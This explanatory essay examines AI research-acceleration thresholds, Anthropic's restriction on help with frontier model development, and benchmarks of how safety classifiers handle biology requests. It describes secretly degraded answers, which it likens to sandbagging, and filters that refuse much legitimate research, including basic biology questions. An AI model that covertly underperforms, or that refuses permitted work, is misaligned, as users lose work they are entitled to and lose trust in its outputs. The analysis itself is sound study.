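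Self-reports tend to overstate how much time AI saves, partly because people have to imagine how long a task would have taken without it. They may forget the time they spent correcting the model, and Kwa suggests that coding with AI is often more fun, which could make it feel faster. People also remember huge savings on tasks that weren't worth much. Anthropic tried to avoid this last problem by asking its staff only about projects they would have worked on anyway.

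Trials can also underestimate uplift. They usually time one person on a task chosen in advance. This design doesn't measure what a researcher gains by running six agents at once or attempting a project that used to be impossible.

### What biologists can test

Researchers can run more direct tests of uplift in biology and chemistry. Anthropic organised three for Mythos 5, all with small groups:

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Outcome |
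|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for a novel chemical weapon | Ten PhD chemists working alone | Seven with the model, three with only the internet | Significant uplift over the internet-only group |
| Planning for a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user | A scoring rubric | Moderate to high uplift on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
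| Protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Three specialist and three generalist teams | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Outside experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale that Anthropic published. A score of 0 means the model was no more useful than a textbook or simple web search, 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offered insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

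Anthropic considered the crop exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 was close to its threshold for novel weapons. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5 = 20%). Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The two exercises suggest that the model closes much of the expertise gap between generalists and specialists, at least on this task.

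Even so, these exercises have a great advantage over any available test of AI research as a whole, because a few people can finish the task in days and experts can grade the result. A similar test of aggregate AI progress would require forbidding a random half of AI companies to use AI, then comparing all the companies' models a year later. No company would agree to this, and there are too few companies for a reliable comparison.

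A company could instead randomly assign some of its own teams to work without AI. But the teams share code, discoveries and computing power, and they all contribute to the same model, so the teams without AI would still benefit from the other teams' work. A trial like this might show how much faster individual researchers finish their tasks with AI. The company would still need a formula like Kwa's, with its disputed assumptions, to estimate the effect on the pace of progress.

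### What would show that Anthropic is wrong?

Without a trial, the best evidence would be a series of models that improve at twice the old rate while computing power grows no faster than before. One model would not be enough because the index scores are so uncertain. METR has recommended measuring how efficiently new methods use computing power and how much a company spends on each input to its research. These measures could give an earlier warning. If methods started improving much faster without a matching rise in staff or chips, automated research would be the obvious explanation.

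The claim that Claude can't replace researchers would be in doubt if a model passed 85% on CoBench, or if staff began handing over whole projects, including the choice of what to study. Research judgment matters most, since both Anthropic and METR identify it as the main weakness. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, five months later, the figure was 64%. These results suggest that the weakness is shrinking, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected these moments for the researchers' mistakes.

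### What other developers report

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This milestone is separate from the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's figures have the same ambiguity as Anthropic's. Agents now work far more hours than people, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Agents also do very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI gives no figure for overall progress. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the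 tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

To apply its own acceleration threshold, Google DeepMind would likewise have to separate the effect of automated research from the effects of more chips and staff.

### Judging their own models

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still like developers to follow thresholds as originally written, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count a crossing.

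Anthropic's record partly supports this view. The company dropped its entry-level threshold two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule out, and in July it made the acceleration test harder to meet. It had a reasonable argument for each change, but Mowshowitz worries that a developer will always have one. Still, Anthropic has published much that weakens its own case, including its falling confidence and the existence of Model 2. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports, now thinks they are valuable.

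Outside review helps only if the reviewers are free to disagree. METR publicly criticised the February report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it did not remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's oversight trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

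Anthropic could also change what it does when it isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In biology, it wasn't fully sure whether Mythos 5 could help novices with known weapons, so it assumed the model could and applied the safeguards. In AI research, it acknowledges it might miss recent acceleration but treats the threshold as uncrossed. If it applied the biology rule to AI research, it would have to start the extra security work, monitoring and outside review before it had proof of a doubling. Most of that burden would fall on Anthropic, not its customers.

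## What happened when Anthropic restricted help with frontier model development?

Anthropic has also tried putting some of the burden on its customers. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included a safeguard against "frontier LLM development" and gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in the data for a model's first and largest stage of training
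- distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads training across many chips
- designing accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the safeguard made Fable 5 less useful for frontier model development. It ended this secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

### The hidden version

Anthropic left the safeguard out of its launch announcement, which promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI pointed out that the safeguard appeared instead on page 13 of the system card.

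*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from those organisations, and they used Fable 5 no more than other customers did, at least 30% of their traffic would be affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, at least 3% would be. An AI laboratory could therefore find the model noticeably worse while almost everyone else saw no change, which is presumably what Anthropic intended.

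The estimate also measures how often the safeguard would act, which is different from how often it would be right.

### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from both open-source researchers who dislike Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried for researchers who develop AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

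Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating they were. Others also rejected the reason for the rule, which was that AI might speed up its own development. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) wrote that this still felt like science fiction.

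On June 10 Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Its account for developers, ClaudeDevs, gave the fullest explanation in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. With a hidden one, Anthropic could target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

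Making a block visible can increase false positives, because someone trying to get around it can tell whether each attempt worked. The developer can respond by blocking a wider range of similar requests, but this also blocks harmless ones. A narrower range may be enough if people can't tell when they have been blocked.

Secrecy probably would not have stopped a determined rival for long. One commenter on the essay argued that a Chinese laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the safeguard would mostly fool ordinary users. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability might not know what was missing. That is a fair point about a single answer, but a well-funded laboratory could compare many, and it could already learn from Anthropic's system card which ones to distrust.

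The essay also argued that if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, it is odd that Anthropic used them for AI research but not for cyberattacks or biology, where misuse seems more urgent. The statement from ClaudeDevs did not address this.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Its apps now sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude received a refusal with a reason, and could choose to send the request to another model. The new text dropped the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. It also dropped a phrase linking the safeguard to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

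### What hidden blocks would have cost

According to the essay, Anthropic's earlier classifiers became more accurate because users complained when harmless requests were blocked, but users can't report blocks they don't know about. The hidden safeguard could also have expanded without anyone outside the company noticing, because users who got weaker answers could not have known whether the model had become worse or the restriction wider.

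Anthropic could have checked a sample of the hidden interventions itself, because it keeps all traffic from models of this class for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But a reviewer reading a request for training code may not be able to tell whether it came from a rival or a student, and a student unaware of the intervention would have had no reason to write in and explain.

The damage would also have extended to people whose requests were never flagged. An engineer whose training run failed would have had to wonder whether the model's advice was deliberately poor. Anyone testing Fable 5 against other models would have had a similar problem. One developer replying to ClaudeDevs welcomed the change because testers could now separate results by the model that produced them.

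Safety researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability, and they study it because a model with goals of its own might use it to deceive people. The essay pointed out that Anthropic had deliberately built the same behaviour into a product. The system card discusses the danger of a model undermining research at other AI developers, and Anthropic had to remove a footnote about models with the hidden safeguard from that discussion.

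The comparison has limits, since Anthropic did disclose the practice, though inconspicuously, and the author does not accuse the company of wanting to harm humanity. The author objects to the precedent, because once a developer secretly weakens some answers for a good reason, users have to trust it not to do so for a bad one.

### Three principles for one rule

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was concerned Claude could speed up developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. This is a definition based on a principle, and the three examples show how to apply it.

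Anthropic's examples only illustrate the rule, unlike the agents listed in the 2012 US policy on dual-use research, so a request can be covered without matching any example. A request that matches one may still be allowed if the work isn't "frontier", but the card gives no cutoff for that word, such as an amount of computing power.

Anthropic has since given two other reasons. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising their own chips. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, describes the blocked category as help with developing competing AI models, which the company's commercial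 terms restrict.

These reasons often point the same way, but they can lead to different decisions. Five hypothetical users show where:

| User | Matches an example? | Speeds up a developer with weaker safeguards? | Helps build a competing model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pretraining a large model | Yes | Depends on its safeguards | Yes |
| Academic training a small model | Yes, apart from the word "frontier" | Very unlikely | Probably not |
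| Interpretability researcher, who studies how trained models work inside | No | Unlikely | No |
| Project testing whether different pretraining makes models safer | Yes | Possibly, if others reuse its methods | Depends on who will use the model |
| Startup designing AI chips | Yes | Only indirectly, through its customers | Not directly |

The large laboratory is a harder case than it looks, because applying the safety principle means comparing its safeguards with Anthropic's, and a request for help with a data pipeline would not reveal those safeguards. If the laboratory were more careful than Anthropic, the principle would favour helping it, but the examples and the commercial terms would still favour blocking.

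The academic should be free to continue, since a small model poses little of the danger that worries Anthropic. However, the code for spreading a training run over eight chips can look much like the code for eight thousand, so the classifier may be unable to distinguish the two if the academic doesn't mention the scale.

The interpretability researcher's work fits none of the three examples but may still require running a large model across many chips. The essay's author asked friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. After the change, a commenter reported falling back to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, a task far removed from building a frontier model.

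The examples and the principle conflict in the case of the safety-pretraining project. The project needs a pretraining pipeline, which is the first item on Anthropic's original list. If the project succeeds, other developers could adopt the stronger safeguards that Anthropic says they may lack. Anthropic can reply that a pipeline built for safety experiments also works for training a more capable model, so an exemption based on the user's stated purpose would be easy to abuse. That risk is a good reason to ask for more information about the project, but not to treat it like a rival's product.

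The chip startup might be designing a low-power chip that cleans up speech in a hearing aid. Such a chip is also a machine-learning accelerator, but none of Anthropic's three reasons would justify blocking help with it. A startup that designs chips for large data centres is harder to judge, because its products could make training cheaper for careful and careless developers alike. An American startup adds to the national lead that Anthropic wants to protect, and one that supplies an adversary reduces it, though both could ask the same technical question.

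A narrower rule could cover help with training runs above a stated size and with chip design for named countries or companies. It would exempt the academic and the hearing-aid designer but be easier to evade, because users could leave out the size of the run or their employer's name.

### Blocking help before the threshold

Anthropic restricted a model's help with AI research, though it had judged the model to be below its threshold for automated research. The same system card described the model as "well below the capability level of our human engineers".

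These positions are compatible because a model can give a rival valuable help without replacing Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic took a similar precaution in biology. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons but still added broader classifiers to Fable 5, because that judgment was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

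The evidence was much stronger in biology, where experts had graded how much the model helped. For AI research, Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risks of acceleration were, and the card gives no estimate of how much Fable 5 would speed up another developer.

That estimate would depend on the baseline. A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets help, so the visible safeguard removes only the advantage Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8 and any other models the user can get. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. That difference could matter to a university or a small company. OpenAI and Google probably lose less, because they have strong models of their own, including unreleased ones. The rule therefore restricts some developers Anthropic has reason to worry about, along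 with many it doesn't, and slows its largest rivals least.

The restriction does not depend on a threshold, so Anthropic's policy also does not specify what evidence would justify lifting it. To specify that, the company would first have to decide how much acceleration of other developers is too much.

### Protecting the public or the business?

Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that a technical safeguard would affect the developers most willing to break those terms, whom a contract alone would not stop. It told Fortune that such terms are standard in the industry.

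This made the safeguard look to critics like a way to protect Anthropic's sales. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. In its system card, Anthropic called the first version of the safeguard one of its "competitive use safeguards".

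In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the hidden version a serious mistake but defended the restriction itself. He thought Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even for partly competitive reasons, since a business doesn't normally have to supply its competitors with its best tools.

The wording of the rule suggests that Anthropic had both commercial and safety motives. A small specialised model can also take customers from Claude, so Anthropic would have good reason to block many more requests if it cared only about sales. A rule based only on safety would need some way to exempt developers with strong safeguards. Anthropic has announced no such exemption, and describing the blocked category as "competing AI models" makes one harder to justify, because even an extremely careful developer can be a competitor.

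Anthropic's motive matters less if the rule prevents serious harm, but it affects how much outsiders should trust the company to decide alone what to block. Anthropic gains when it blocks a borderline request from a rival, while a mistaken block hurts the user. In biology, it loses business when it blocks too much, so its commercial interest favors blocking less.

### Who should have the best research tools?

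Anthropic continued to use its strongest models for its own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that this let the frontier advance while worsening the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and that everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

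The frontier could keep moving under Howard's rule, perhaps quickly. The second-best laboratory could use the leading model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop, while the others used its model to overtake it in turn. No company could keep the best research tools to itself for long.

Howard is right that Anthropic's safeguard can't slow Anthropic and can only increase its lead by holding back the companies behind it. A larger lead could make the world safer if Anthropic used the extra time to test its models and was willing to slow down. It could also leave decisions about a very powerful technology with a small group of people who answer mainly to their shareholders. The essay's author knows and respects many people at Anthropic but still worried about this, because a few of them had turned AI research from an ordinary use of Claude into a restricted one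 overnight.

Anthropic's best reply is that sharing everything might not spread power safely. If several developers obtain dangerous capabilities and one has poor safeguards, the public is at risk even if the others are careful. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse other developers' safeguards are than Anthropic's, and Anthropic published no comparison to support the restriction.

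Making the fallback visible did little to answer this objection. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### Where the safeguard applies now

Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over an unrelated matter. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a technique for bypassing the safeguards had led to US export controls, and that the models returned on July 1 with a new classifier against that technique.

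The restriction on frontier LLM development still applies to Fable 5 and also covers Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives slightly different examples. It no longer lists pretraining pipelines, although they may still be covered, and it adds "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that makes a chip do a particular calculation efficiently. The addition fits the spokesperson's concern about adversaries' chips, but the page doesn't explain which chips count as non-standard.

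According to the same page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Old training code in a project folder could therefore trigger the safeguard even if an interpretability researcher asked about something else.

Researchers may also have to pay for the mistake. When the classifier stops a request of this kind before Fable answers, Anthropic charges for the text the user sent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), a request with 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1, and the answer from the fallback model costs extra. Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that this category of block has one of the lowest false positive rates.

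The classifier could wrongly block very few requests and still have a large share of its blocks be mistakes. For example, if it flagged 300 of every million requests and half of those flags were mistakes, it would wrongly block only 0.015% of all requests, but a researcher whose request was blocked would have a 50% chance of having been blocked by mistake. Anthropic's pages on the safeguard don't give the share of requests that are wrongly blocked or the share of blocks that are mistakes.

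Anthropic has extended the restriction to Opus 5.5, whose flagged requests go to Opus 5. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5 has no such restriction. That absence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy of matching safeguards to each model's abilities, because Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5's underlying model on the company's capability index. Fable 5 may be better at the tasks that Anthropic restricts, but a user blocked on Fable 5 can still put the same question to Opus 5.

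Anthropic has trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and life-science organisations. Its help pages describe no equivalent for AI safety researchers, although these researchers are among the people most likely to have a good reason for making a request that gets blocked.

It is less clear whether the restriction applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the model has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards but doesn't mention the restriction on AI research. Anthropic also left the restriction out of the launch announcement for Fable 5, so the omission doesn't show that the company dropped it.

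The AI research thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published don't make refusing customers' requests the standard response. Either company could still have a rule like Anthropic's, because these frameworks don't list every product rule. Anthropic's own policy doesn't mention its restriction either.

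## Which definitions can a classifier apply to a request?

Anthropic's restriction on frontier LLM development works only if a classifier can recognise the requests the restriction covers. The classifier has to decide while the user waits, usually from the text of the exchange alone, whereas a human reviewer could ask what the project is for. Some definitions of dangerous research are much easier to apply under these conditions than others.

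### From written rules to a cut-off

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns a constitution into a working filter:

1. Staff write one set of categories to allow and another to block. In the version for chemical weapons, the allowed set includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked set includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
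2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers that fit each category.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms.
4. Engineers train the classifier on the results, along with a stock of harmless text, until it can score how likely an exchange is to be harmful.
5. They choose a cut-off, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

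The allowed categories do much to keep refusals down. Without them, the classifier would learn from many examples of harmful chemistry but have little to help it tell these apart from harmless chemistry.

Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Suppose 100 dangerous requests arrive among a million harmless ones. A high cut-off might catch 80 of the dangerous requests and block 200 harmless ones, while a lower cut-off might catch 95 and block 5,000. Sharma and colleagues tried many cut-offs and kept those that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives.

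The reported effects on real traffic vary enormously:

| Classifier | Weapons its rules covered | Effect on Claude's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | False positives of about 1.74% |
| Chemical version, 2025 | Chemical only | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
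| Production version, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Refused 0.05% |

The 0.38-point figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the new system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

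When Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's new classifier directly with the older design, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that figure compares classifiers that had different rules and protected different models. The new system was also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

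The average false positive rate over all traffic is a poor measure of how often the filter affects scientists, because most Claude users aren't asking about chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemist could run into the filter often even if the overall rate stayed tiny.

The 2026 system also shows how limited compute restricts the choice of definition. Its first stage is a "probe" that reads patterns in the model's internal activity, which takes almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a slower classifier, and fewer than one in a hundred of those end in a refusal. The slower classifier never examines the exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on, so a subtle definition is useful only if the probe can pick out the exchanges that might meet it.

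Developers can also set the cut-off to block more than the rule is meant to cover. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only material in this margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and it kept a smaller one for biology after rewriting the constitution in August.

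### What a request shows

The definitions in US research policy and AI companies' frameworks depend on seven kinds of information, only some of which a request contains.

| Element | What someone has to establish | Does the request show it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named agent | Is the pathogen or toxin on the list? | Usually, if the user names it | Attached data |
| Type of experiment | Is this a restricted kind of work? | Often, but a project may span many requests | The whole conversation or project |
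| Intended outcome | What should the work produce, and what else might it produce? | Partly | Project plans and expert review |
| User's identity and purpose | Who is asking, and why? | Only as an unverified claim | Account checks and trusted access |
| Baseline knowledge | What could this person do without the model? | No | Uplift studies |
| Scale of computing | How large is the training run? | Sometimes | Project files and records of computer use |
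| Effect on the pace of AI progress | Would this help make AI improve faster overall? | No | Evidence from whole companies over months |

A list of **named agents** suits a classifier best, because the classifier mainly has to recognise names and their synonyms. But harmless requests can also name a listed agent, such as a patient's question about an anthrax vaccine. Developers can refine the list by topic, as *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does with three tiers that range from catastrophic topics to harmless related biology.

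**The type of experiment** is often clear when a user asks for help with a procedure. But a project involves many requests, and each may look ordinary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) warns that a classifier that judges each message separately, with no memory of the conversation, can miss harm that builds up gradually. Anthropic's 2026 classifier reads the answer in the context of the conversation. To detect patterns across many requests, a developer needs account records, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

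**The intended outcome** is visible if the user states it. A classifier can recognise a plain request to make a virus more transmissible, but it is much less able to judge whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of an outcome that nobody mentioned. Experts disagreed about that kind of risk even after reading a project description and working through the government's questions, and a classifier usually has less information than they did.

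A classifier can't verify **identity and purpose** from the request alone, since anyone can write that they develop vaccines. When US export controls required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Verification works better when a developer can do it in advance. Anthropic now lets organisations apply for access to its Mythos models through separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

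A request does not show the user's **baseline knowledge**, so a developer can only estimate it beforehand, for a whole topic and a typical user. High-school chemistry, for example, is presumably allowed because any textbook teaches it. A classifier can then judge a request by its topic instead of its uplift, but it will treat a novice and an expert the same way.

A training script or configuration file may show how much compute a run uses, but a user can ask about a bug in the code without mentioning the amount.

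A classifier can't determine **the effect on the pace of AI progress** from a single request, because that effect comes from many answers combined. The developer has to decide in advance which kinds of help matter in aggregate, and the classifier can only apply that decision.

A classifier can therefore apply a list fairly directly, but it can apply a definition based on outcomes only roughly. If the definition is based on uplift or acceleration, people must first translate it into topics, and any mistakes they make will carry over into the classifier's decisions.

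### Do filters respond to the hazard or to the wording?

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing safeguards separate legitimate biology from dangerous biology. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional "red-team" tasks in which the danger becomes clear only when someone analyses the attached data. One routine task involves designing small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers might.

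The study tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with software for opening files and running programs. Eight used Claude models, four used GPT models, two used Grok and two used Gemini. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed threats. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

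Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a linear correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. Their routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The red-team tasks avoided the most obvious terms but still contained technical language that a filter might recognise.

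The correlation alone is weak evidence for this. Imagine three filters that understand biology equally well but have different cut-offs:

| Filter | Routine tasks refused | Red-team tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 30% | 40% |
| Strict | 60% | 75% |

The correlation between the two columns is almost exactly 1, although all three filters block threats more often than legitimate work. A high correlation may only mean that some providers are stricter than others. The 16 configurations are also not independent, since half use Claude models and the Opus models were the strictest on both sets of tasks.

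The comparison between the two sets is more informative. A refusal rate alone mixes selective filters with blanket ones, as *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) points out. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biology prompts, therefore also uses a measure called Youden's J. Applied to the two sets of tasks here, it would be:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

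A filter that refuses every request or none scores 0. The three hypothetical filters score between 5 and 15 percentage points. Nearly all the real configurations score below 0, so they were not responding to the hazard.

Several explanations besides wording remain possible. A filter that examined only the user's message could not have detected a danger in the attached data. Some of the routine tasks involve dual-use work, which a provider may have chosen to refuse. Or the filters may respond to biology as a whole rather than to particular words.

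Fable 5, which was not in the study, seems to have done the last of these at launch. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and exam questions on anatomy and physiology. Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?" These requests contain no alarming words, but they were about biology, most of which Anthropic had deliberately blocked.

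The results therefore support the broader conclusion that the filters responded to what a request appeared to be about, which was a poor guide to whether it was dangerous. To test how much the wording itself matters, researchers could describe the same task in both alarming and neutral terms and compare the refusals.

### Does it help to reason first?

In a second experiment, Wintermute and colleagues told the models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to judge it instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they received the tasks as ordinary work. At best, they refused about three more of the 46 threats. The estimate is rough because provider filters blocked so many attempts that few of the models' own decisions were left to count.

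The models also raised more false alarms. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks when judging them, compared with 4% when doing them. If those figures are comparable, the difference is about ten of the 61 legitimate tasks. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, since telling a model that there might be a concern encourages it to find one. Reasoning may still help with doubtful cases, but this experiment doesn't show that it separates threats from legitimate work any better overall.

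### What happens when the classifier has the data

If filters miss threats because they never receive the relevant data, supplying it should help. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of this idea. The company, which helped build the benchmark, took 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones and put the data directly into the text that six open-source classifiers would read. It published enough detail on four of them to compare both kinds of error:

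| Classifier | Threats flagged | Routine tasks flagged | J, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | About −3 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −3 |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% | Below −26 |

Llama Guard 4 did best, but apparently not because it recognised biological weapons. It applied its category for such weapons to legitimate research 34 times and to threats only three times. It flagged the threats under a category for the abuse of code tools, possibly just because code or data files were present.

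Shieldstral gives each request a score, and users choose the cut-off. In LatchBio's test, it scored a random threat above a random routine task only 41% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Changing the cut-off cannot correct this, because it does not change how the requests are ranked.

The routine tasks that most classifiers refused included a malaria project, a study of a virus that causes meningitis and a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the disease names triggered the refusals. This fits the inference from the larger benchmark, and a lack of data can't explain these refusals. But LatchBio didn't repeat the tasks with the names removed, so the suspicion is untested.

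The results for gpt-oss-safeguard bear most directly on principle-based definitions, because LatchBio gave it one. LatchBio told it to refuse anything that provided "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons and to allow general, educational or defensive work that didn't. On the malaria project, which aimed to spread a genetic change through mosquitoes, the classifier's written reasoning acknowledged the defensive purpose but concluded that such a specific design must provide meaningful uplift. On the red-team tasks, the classifier reasoned its way to a harmless verdict in 84% of attempts. The instructions never specified what to compare the uplift with, and the classifier had no way to find out.

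These were mostly small, general-purpose classifiers without tools for analysing biological data, and only Llama Guard 4's published categories explicitly mention biological weapons. Their failures don't show how well a commercial system would do with the same data. A specialised classifier can also make mistakes, because knowing exactly what a protein is doesn't show what someone will do with it. The one in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* raised three false alarms, all for proteins that came from a tick or disease-causing bacteria but have medical or research uses.

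### Screening 52,000 abstracts

A scientific abstract describes a project more fully than most chat messages do, so it should be easier to classify. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. They first applied a list, searching for dangerous agents and related keywords, which kept 2,361 papers (4.5%). They then applied a set of principles, using GPT-4.1 to score the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC, three concerned pandemic pathogens, and five concerned how much sensitive technical detail the abstract revealed.

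The model scored each paper three times, and 232 of the 1,000 averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria. Of these, 114 met a DURC criterion and 142 met a pandemic-pathogen criterion; some met both. If the remaining papers from the keyword search were similar, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the whole collection. This estimate is rough because the newest papers aren't a random sample and the keyword search may have missed others.

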